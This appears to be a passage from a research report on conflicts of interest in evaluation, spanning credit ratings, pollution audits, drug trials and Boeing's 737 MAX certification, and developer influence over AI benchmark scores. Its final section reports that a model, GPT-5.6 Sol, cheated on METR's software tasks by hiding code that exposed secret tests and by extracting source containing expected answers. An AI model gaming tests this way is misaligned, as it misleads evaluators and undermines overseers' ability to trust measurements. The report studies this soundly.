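The agencies said that inaccurate ratings were limited to these securities and resulted from their complexity. Herpfer and Maturana tested that claim on ordinary company loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. On a 2005 Disney credit line, for example, the interest rate would stay the same if Disney's rating fell from A+ to A, but a further fall to A- would raise it by a hundredth of a percentage point, which could cost Disney up to $225,000 a year. The borrower, which would have to pay this extra interest, also pays the rating agency's fee.

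Herpfer and Maturana followed 1,988 such loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. On average, a one-notch downgrade would have raised the borrower's interest rate by 0.137 percentage points. Agencies downgraded borrowers in 2.6% of quarters. When the rate increase from a downgrade was one standard deviation larger (roughly 0.12 percentage points), the chance of a downgrade that quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, about a quarter of the average. When Herpfer and Maturana compared only quarters within the same loan, the chance was 1.4 points lower, more than half the average. Agencies also took longer to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost the borrower more.

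This could still be innocent if companies that expected to do well had agreed to harsher penalties for a downgrade. The comparison within a single loan makes that less likely, because the company chose the terms before any of the ratings in question. Herpfer and Maturana made several further checks:

- They looked at loans whose interest rate depended on accounting ratios instead of credit ratings, where a downgrade triggers no extra interest. The pattern was absent.
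- When two agencies rated the same borrower, they checked which rating determined the interest rate. An agency was more reluctant to downgrade when its own rating was the decisive one.
- They examined oil, gas and mining companies after commodity prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, when borrowers could hardly have hidden the bad news. Downgrades were concentrated among the companies that would lose least from them.

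Some other results are less firm. If agencies were protecting weak borrowers, those borrowers should have been closer to default than others with the same rating. Herpfer and Maturana found a statistically significant difference when comparing companies within the same industry and year, but not in their basic comparison. Agencies also seemed more willing to grant upgrades that saved a borrower money, though this effect was at best weakly significant in the main tests.

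Knowing about the conflict appears to have helped some investors. The banks that made the loans charged a margin over the benchmark rate that was about 6% larger when the terms gave agencies a stronger reason to hold back. Investors who bought the loans later didn't seem to demand the same compensation, but this comparison covers only 75 traded loans. If the comparison is right, the investors furthest from the borrower were harmed most.

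Herpfer and Maturana also found no sign that S&P became more willing to impose costly downgrades after its settlement, in which it had renewed its commitment to rating quality. However, their data end in December 2016, less than two years after S&P settled and just before Moody's did. Downgrades are rare, so a modest improvement over so short a period would be easy to miss. The longer record is more discouraging, since they found no clear change after the 2008 crisis, when the threat of lawsuits might have made agencies more careful.

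### Competition between agencies

More competition among rating agencies could improve ratings by giving investors alternatives, but it may also let issuers shop for favorable ratings, since issuers choose the agency. Becker and Milbourn, in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), studied the growth of Fitch, which became a serious third rival to Moody's and S&P. As Fitch expanded, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and predicted defaults less well.

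Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. The rise alone would prove little, because the two agencies might have been too strict before. But if Fitch had forced them to correct this, their ratings should have predicted default better.

This design has a weakness, because Fitch didn't gain customers at random and may have grown fastest in industries whose credit ratings were already changing for other reasons. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) also used Fitch's market share to measure competition, and found no link with inflated ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Their finding removes much of the support for a general rule that competition inflates company bond ratings.

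Evidence from other markets is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 and found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023) found that S&P's ratings in Japan rose relative to those in other countries after its local rival JCR obtained official US recognition. The Japanese result fits the idea that agencies become more lenient when their market power weakens, but higher ratings alone don't show that the ratings were inflated.

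The disagreement over Fitch weakens the case for predicting how a market will behave from the number of evaluators in it. It does not affect the Indian and loan studies, because they directly measure how an agency responds to its client.

### Inflation when investors pay

Investors, like issuers, can have a reason to want high credit ratings. Fazeli studied Egan-Jones, an American agency paid by investors, to test whether this arrangement avoids the problem with issuer-paid ratings. Insurers that buy its ratings benefit from high ones because a better rating lowers the capital they must hold. They would especially like a high rating on a bond that pays a high interest rate, since they could earn more without setting aside more capital.

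An Egan-Jones rating can help insurers even if it isn't the highest a bond receives. When a bond has two ratings, insurers must use the lower one, and when it has three or more, they use the second lowest. Suppose Moody's rates a bond at the equivalent of BB+ and S&P rates it BBB-. The insurer must treat it as BB+ and hold $4.60 in capital per $100. If Egan-Jones then rates it BBB, the second-lowest rating becomes BBB-, and the charge drops to $1.30.

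Fazeli compared bonds issued between 2013 and 2015 in the same regulatory risk category. After controlling for features of the bond and its issuer, Fazeli found that Egan-Jones gave better ratings to bonds with higher yields. Moody's ratings didn't show the same pattern, and a difference this large between the agencies would arise by chance in about 1 in 27 samples ($p = 0.037$).

This is weaker evidence of inflation than the Indian study's. Fazeli didn't test whether the favoured bonds defaulted more often, so Egan-Jones might have been right that the market was overcharging those borrowers. The inflation should also have been strongest where one extra notch would reduce an insurer's capital charge. It was stronger at one such threshold, but the result was reversed at the next, and both results were at most weakly significant.

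Other research favours the investor-paid agency. Fazeli reports that Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2016) found that Egan-Jones responded faster than Moody's to changing conditions and more evenly to good and bad news. Herpfer and Maturana cite Xia (2014), who found that investor-paid ratings had a disciplining effect on issuer-paid ones. Changing who pays may therefore improve ratings on average but create a new conflict with the regulator whose rules rely on them.

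Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, makes a different objection, that removing an incentive to inflate ratings doesn't give an agency the skill to make them accurate. His example is S&P between July 2007 and June 2009. Sales of new securities backed by subprime mortgages had almost stopped, so S&P could win hardly any new fees by being lenient, yet it kept many old ratings high. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted losses on 292 of the 400 subprime bonds in a set of market indices. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade (BBB- or better), including 24 at AAA. In July, UBS expected investors to lose everything on 257 bonds, 39 of which S&P rated investment grade. All 257 eventually defaulted with a total loss.

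Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the necessary skill after decades in a business that didn't reward it. The forecasts come from UBS reports that he wrote, so he is not a neutral judge, but the actual defaults confirmed the forecasts.

Lucas's test doesn't remove the conflict as completely as he suggests. The banks that had arranged the subprime securities still needed ratings for other products, and a mass downgrade would have amounted to a public admission that the earlier ratings were wrong. His test is also hard to reconcile with the settlements, which describe agencies holding back downgrades for business reasons. Lucas still shows that a rating can be bad without a conflict of interest having caused it. He is arguing against the proposal to assign agencies to issuers at random, and an evaluator chosen that way could be disinterested and still bad at the job.

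### When inflation is large

Rating agencies favored clients that brought in more income. Indian agencies gave more generous ratings to firms that bought additional services, and lenders' protection against a weakening borrower failed most often when the agency could earn more from that borrower. Herpfer and Maturana also cite research that found agencies gave more optimistic ratings to complex securities from large clients that brought them more business.

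How much a product's rating is inflated seems to depend mostly on how much room analysts have for judgement. Complex securities gave them plenty, and Griffin and Tang found that they used it to raise ratings. Ratings of simpler products were also inflated, which counts against the agencies' claim that complexity was the cause. But the measured effects are modest, averaging 0.3 notches, which is too little to give a bad borrower a good rating.

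A small bias matters more when rules attach a large reward to one particular grade. The estimated gap in India was about three times larger near the important cut-offs, though the reservation about how Baghai and Becker selected those cases applies here. Such rules can also make investors want inflated ratings instead of opposing them, as in Fazeli's account of insurers. Inflation should be smallest when the client is minor, the product is simple, the rating is well away from any cut-off, and investors use it only for information.

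### How far the comparison reaches

A credit rating is a prediction, and nobody can rerun a company's next five years to see whether BBB was the right grade. An AI evaluation is an experiment that an outsider with the same model and test can repeat. If a developer reports 44 successes in 100 hacking tasks and three competent outsiders each find about 60, the developer will have to explain the difference within weeks. This weakens the comparison with ratings, at least for models that outsiders can test properly. Repeat testing helps much less before a model's release, or when the developer withholds the version without safeguards.

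Defaults provide a check on credit ratings that dangerous-capability evaluations lack. The Indian default study covered 18,707 observations, of which 706 preceded a default within a year, enough to reveal a difference of about 1 percentage point. AI developers have no comparable record because they release few major models and serious misuse is rare or hidden. Even the absence of a disaster may reflect a safe model, good safeguards or luck. If agencies shaded ratings that defaults could later expose, developers have more room to shade evaluations that later events are unlikely to expose. The comparison with credit ratings is therefore stronger for judgements about rare dangers than for scores that anyone can reproduce.

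## What paid inspections and manufacturers' own tests show

Pollution is easier to check than credit risk, because a second inspector can visit the same chimney a few days later and repeat the test. Economists have used such repeat visits to measure how often inspectors misreport when the company they inspect pays them. The best evidence comes from India, where researchers and a regulator changed the inspection rules for a randomly chosen group of factories.

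### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and send their findings to the plant and the state regulator. Safeguards against collusion included a limit of three consecutive years with the same client, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's licence for false reports.

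*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all called this system's results unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A full set of measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement and reviewed them only cursorily.

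The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The old rules continued to apply to 240 of them. At the other 233, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
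- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same outlet or chimney and typically within ten days. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where or when.
- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

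The bonus scheme left the average fee unchanged:

$$0.5 \times 52{,}500 + 0.25 \times 40{,}000 + 0.25 \times 35{,}000 = 45{,}000$$

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers a second measurement for both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors reported 73% of plants as being between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. If this cluster had formed because plants saw no reason to clean up more than the law required, the back-checks would have found it too.

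The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring properly. If so, some auditors made clean plants look dirtier than they were, which a wish to please the client would not explain.

Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings were within the limits, compared with about 84% of the auditors' readings. The auditors had therefore hidden, on balance, about two thirds of the violations (about 29 of every 44).

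The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 to about 5 in every 100 readings. Some misreporting continued: for airborne particles, auditors still placed 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, compared with only 14% in back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. A stricter comparison, which measured how far each firm's reports strayed from the back-checks, gave a result in the same direction but is less certain ($p = .12$).

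Plants under the new rules also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations.

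Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly kept its severe penalties for extreme violations. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure warning or a power cut in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. More accurate measurement seems to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

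### Which change did the work

The experiment can't show which of the changes made auditors more honest, because every plant under the new rules got the same package. The 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could keep a higher fee or return some of it to the client.

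When accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, the pollution they reported at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This is consistent with the bonus working, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the increase.

After a firm had a back-check at one of the plants it inspected, its reports on plants under the old rules became more accurate, even though those plants still chose and paid the firm. Duflo and colleagues call this finding tentative, but it suggests that checking can improve reports even when the conflict of interest remains.

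Random assignment and payment from a central pool deal most directly with the conflict of interest, but the experiment did not measure the effect of either one separately. Auditors also earned about 21,000 rupees more per plant under the new rules, while doing the measurements properly cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from paying auditors more for the work. This explanation overlaps with the conflict of interest, since a plant that only wants a favourable report has little reason to pay for real measurements.

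The Gujarat experiment is therefore strong evidence that auditors misreport when clients select and pay them and nobody checks their work. It provides less evidence about how much they would misreport if the client paid but someone else checked regularly. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually have colluded with the people making the back-checks. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly by reducing pollution.

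### Garages that compete for drivers

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can gain a reputation for passing cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year. When a customer leaves, the garage may also lose repair work worth far more than the test.

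Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or by 0.09 after they allowed for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so by the smaller figure, one more nearby garage helped about 1 in 100 failing cars to pass.

Areas with many garages might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as better mechanics. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these garages didn't rise with the number of garages nearby.

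The inspection rules allowed a sharper test because they made cheating easier on older cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which the car must complete through ordinary driving. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two unfinished self-checks, while newer cars could have only one. An additional competitor raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points and barely changed the rate for newer cars.

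The response was also stronger at garages less than a year old, which had few loyal customers. Together these patterns are hard to explain without deliberate leniency, although no second inspector retested the cars and garages don't choose their locations at random.

Each rival has a small effect compared with earlier estimates that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of cars that should have failed, though those estimates mostly concern an older test that was easier to manipulate. Most leniency probably doesn't depend on having a competitor within two blocks, since drivers can go a little further. Competition also seems to matter most where cheating is easy, which may be one reason studies of competition among rating agencies reached mixed conclusions.

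### Factory audits when the supplier pays

Western brands often hire auditors to check whether their overseas suppliers use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. Either the brand or the supplier pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company.

The study compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between good and bad employers don't affect the results. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid, from about 6.5 down to 5.9. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Factories tend to improve after each audit, but the study accounted for the number of earlier audits, so improvement probably doesn't explain the 4% difference. A returning auditor may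 have grown friendly with the managers, or may have rechecked the problems found last time and missed new ones.

This study had no back-checks like those in Gujarat, so it can't show how many violations the auditors missed. The payer also wasn't assigned at random, although the brand usually decided who would pay, and Short and colleagues' interviews suggest that this decision didn't depend on the supplier's record.

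The audit team's makeup and training mattered about as much as who paid. Teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. Each additional training course taken by the most highly trained auditor added about 0.14 reported violations, so five courses added slightly more than were lost when the supplier paid instead of the brand.

Misreporting was apparently much worse in Gujarat, possibly because the regulator there had largely stopped reading its audits, whereas brands wanted accurate reports. Brands risked public anger if a supplier's factory collapsed or burned, and they could take their business away from an auditing company that missed too much. But audits can be wrong even when the client wants accurate ones. Short and colleagues recount that in 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as safe weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by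 locked exits and barred windows.

### Drug companies that run their own trials

Manufacturers that test their own products resemble AI developers more closely than garages or auditors do, because the same organisation makes the product, designs the test and profits from a good result. This can lead to fraud. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. Medical research better shows how far a company can influence results without cheating, because it includes thousands of trials with and without commercial sponsors.

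The main review of this evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, published by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical research. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the review's 2017 edition drew on 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. That edition found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, these ratios would imply about 64 favourable results and 67 favourable conclusions among 100 sponsored studies.

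The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less with their results. A company can report its numbers accurately and still describe them favorably, for example by stressing a small benefit and mentioning side effects only briefly.

The evidence on side effects themselves is less clear. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier Cochrane review of 48 papers found sponsored studies less likely to detect harms. The 2017 estimate is in the same direction, but its margin of error includes no difference and even the opposite effect.

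Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials were about as good as other trials on most of the usual measures of quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients at random, hid the assignment and followed up everyone who took part. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. These findings don't support the obvious explanation, that companies run worse trials.

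These measures show whether a trial's result is a fair answer to its question, but a sponsor can also choose the question. Suppose a company tests a new painkiller against half the normal dose of an old one. The trial could be randomized, blinded and complete, and the new drug might still do better only because the dose of the old one was too low. The sponsor can also decide how long the trial lasts, which patients take part and which outcomes count as success. It may then publish one trial and not another, which is the selection among honest results described earlier.

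*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) examined manufacturer-sponsored trials that directly compared drugs for psychosis. The sponsor's own drug came out ahead in 90% of them. Which drug won varied with the sponsor, and the drugs can't all have been better than one another.

Some of the gap also has an innocent cause. Trials are expensive, so companies have good reason to test drugs that earlier work suggests will succeed, while a university may be more willing to test a drug that is less likely to work. Cochrane's comparison can't fully separate this difference in drug choice from bias.

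Similar caution applies to the recent trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone, compared with 80% of those it funded with others. Highly cited trials are more likely to be successful, which raises both figures. Results favoured the sponsor more often in trials that published their full plan (90%) than in the rest (84%). This is weak evidence because only 50 trials kept their plans private, but publishing a plan wouldn't necessarily correct a test that was too easy.

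Company-funded studies don't always report more favourable results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at animal experiments on drugs that lower cholesterol. Results were favourable in 9 of the 19 studies with some industry sponsorship and 18 of the 25 without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the usual pattern. A company deciding whether to pay for a large human trial loses money if early results are too optimistic, while an academic may gain from an exciting paper. A sponsor's interest in accuracy seems to depend on how it will use the results.

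### How Boeing certified the 737 MAX

Before a new airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that it meets safety rules. The agency has long delegated much of this work to the manufacturers' employees, who know the designs better and are far more numerous. Boeing selected, paid and managed its employees who did this work, although they represented the FAA when they approved a design or a test. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, while the FAA office that supervised the company had about 45 people.

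Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor sent wrong data to flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time, and pilots' manuals didn't mention the software.

Several official inquiries examined how the aircraft had passed certification. A 2020 timeline from the US Department of Transportation's inspector general shows how the FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing over time. At first the FAA left Boeing in charge of 28 of 87 certification plans (documents that set out how the company would show that part of the aircraft met the rules). By November 2016 Boeing controlled 79 of 91. Earlier that year the company had made MCAS much more powerful. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification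 engineers told the inspector general they hadn't.

An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA hadn't understood MCAS well enough to judge it. The panel also found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA.

The House of Representatives' transportation committee was more critical in its final report on the aircraft (2020). In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. According to the committee, some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about this result and didn't tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

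The committee also described a direct financial stake. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of up to $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so requiring the training could have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone. Boeing later estimated that the crisis cost it more than $18 billion in total. If its managers had foreseen a loss of that size, full disclosure would have been in Boeing's interest, under the honesty condition described earlier, whenever the chance of exposure was above about 0.8%. The pressure to keep up with Airbus made the true stake larger, but even a stake of $1 billion would raise that threshold only to about 5%.

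Boeing may have taken the risk because its staff believed that MCAS was safe and interpreted the warning signs accordingly. Managers with a deadline may also have cared less about a loss that the company might suffer years later. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted one of them the following year. The inquiries don't establish how much each of these factors contributed.

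The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that a regulator can keep formal authority over a test and still lack the information to use that authority. It doesn't show that delegating certification work to manufacturers generally makes aircraft dangerous. Investigators examined the MAX because it had crashed, and nobody examined successful aircraft in the same detail for similar pressures. Major US airlines flew from February 2009 to April 2018 without an accident that killed a passenger, mostly in aircraft whose certification had involved delegation. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Department of Transportation concluded that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA couldn't do without it.

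### Selection, payment and repeat tests

The table compares the cases as they normally worked, so the row for Gujarat describes the old rules.

| Case | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can repeat the test | How soon errors show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat plants | The plant | The plant | Any competent inspector | Within days if someone checks |
| New York garages | The driver | The driver | Any other garage | Rarely, since one car's pollution goes unnoticed |
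| Supplier factories | Usually the brand | The brand or the supplier | Another audit team | At the next audit, or after an accident |
| Drug and device trials | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, sometimes with others | Another sponsor with enough money and patients | Often after years |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, if Boeing supplied the data | 17 months after the first airline flights |

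Factory audits reported 8% fewer violations when the factory paid for them, while Gujarat's system of plant-paid audits hid two thirds of violations. These figures measure different things, but the range suggests that who pays isn't the only thing that determines how inaccurate the reports will be. In the factory audits, the brand usually chose the auditor and cared about the findings even when it didn't pay. In Gujarat, the plant chose and paid the auditor and the regulator gave the audits little attention, so hardly anyone with influence over the auditor wanted accurate reports.

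Being able to repeat a test also helps little unless somebody does it and knows what to look for. A second inspector could easily have taken new readings at the plants in Gujarat, yet false readings remained normal until back-checks became routine. Repeating a drug trial wouldn't reveal that the comparison was unfair, because the second trial would have the same flaw, so an outsider would have to design a different trial.

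An AI developer that tests its own model selects and pays the evaluator, as Boeing did, and can choose the questions, as a drug company can. Both comparisons are weaker once the model is released, because outsiders can then test it without recruiting patients or building an aircraft. The FAA's experience suggests that before release, even an evaluator with legal authority may not know which results to ask for.

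## Developer control over capability scores

A developer can often get a high score to show customers without misreporting anything, by choosing which version of the model to enter or what software to run it with. Outside organisations ran several of the tests described here, and the developer controlled only part of the process.

### Choosing among private versions

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the site's chess-style scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

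*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some large developers entered many unreleased versions of a model on a leaderboard, saw the scores privately, and published only the version they preferred. Singh and colleagues used votes collected between January and March 2025 to trace 27 private versions to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private versions from academic labs.

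As with ratings shopping, the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper by Singh and colleagues gives inconsistent simulation results. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions' scores vary, and that Singh and colleagues had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily.

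Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice on the real site. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. LMArena makes much the same point in its defence, noting that the margins overlap. But if Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and their scores as noisy as these, the highest score would have been about 21 points too high on average.

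LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes come in. This is closer to the 21-point figure than the tone of the dispute suggests. If LMArena means 3,000 votes for each version, the gain would be about 19 points at 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes.

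Developers usually test versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap was probably a real difference in quality, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. That argument is fair if the public gets the version that was tested. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build instead of the public one.

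Private entries also give developers more of the site's data. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions instead of one, they more than tripled the share of prompts they collected. In a separate experiment, their model trained on a mixture of 70% Arena data won 49.9% of its comparisons on a test called ArenaHard, up from 23.5% without that data. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human voters. If the advantage does extend to human voters, collecting fresh votes won't remove it, because a model tuned to please Arena's visitors will also please them in new comparisons.

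Both sides have an interest in the dispute. The paper discloses that most of its lead authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena was defending its own rules. LMArena says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could use it, but Singh and colleagues think only some developers knew about it.

By September 2025, LMArena was marking scores from votes on unreleased models as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived. This should remove most of the benefit of a lucky score. Developers may still test many versions and withdraw the ones they don't want, and the public doesn't see the withdrawn versions' scores. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish all of those scores.

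### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

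ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness added about 36 points, and picking the best of the six adapter results added only 1.3 more. The 99.9% run cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 versus $26,098), so the higher score did not come from spending more on computing.

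OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness underrates its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so it can reasonably say that the higher score is closer to what customers get.

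The adapter score is therefore more useful to a buyer judging what Astra can do in OpenAI's products. Someone comparing Astra with another company's model needs the Standard score, unless the other model also had a harness built around its strengths. Custom harnesses can help other models too. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

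OpenAI advertised the 99.9% in its launch post. According to TNW, many reports then compared this with the 7.8% that Sol had scored with the Standard harness, which made the improvement look like 92 points. The improvement was 55 points when both models used the same harness. TNW had also published the mismatched comparison. The launch post quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, a result that ARC Prize obtained with the adapter.

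OpenAI's influence came from designing the features that the adapter uses and deciding which score to promote. It didn't run or score these tests, and the features are documented and available to any programmer. ARC Prize now reports both scores on its leaderboard and labels the conditions, so readers who check it can see the comparison missing from the headline.

### Whether cheating counts as success

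An evaluator can get very different results from the same model and harness by changing what counts as a success. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 software tasks. METR times skilled people on each task, then estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR had three ways of treating these runs:

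- Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. A few long tasks largely determine the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, so reclassifying runs on those tasks can change the estimate substantially. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of those tasks.

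None of the three rules is clearly right, because a copied answer doesn't show whether the model can do the work. The choice also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

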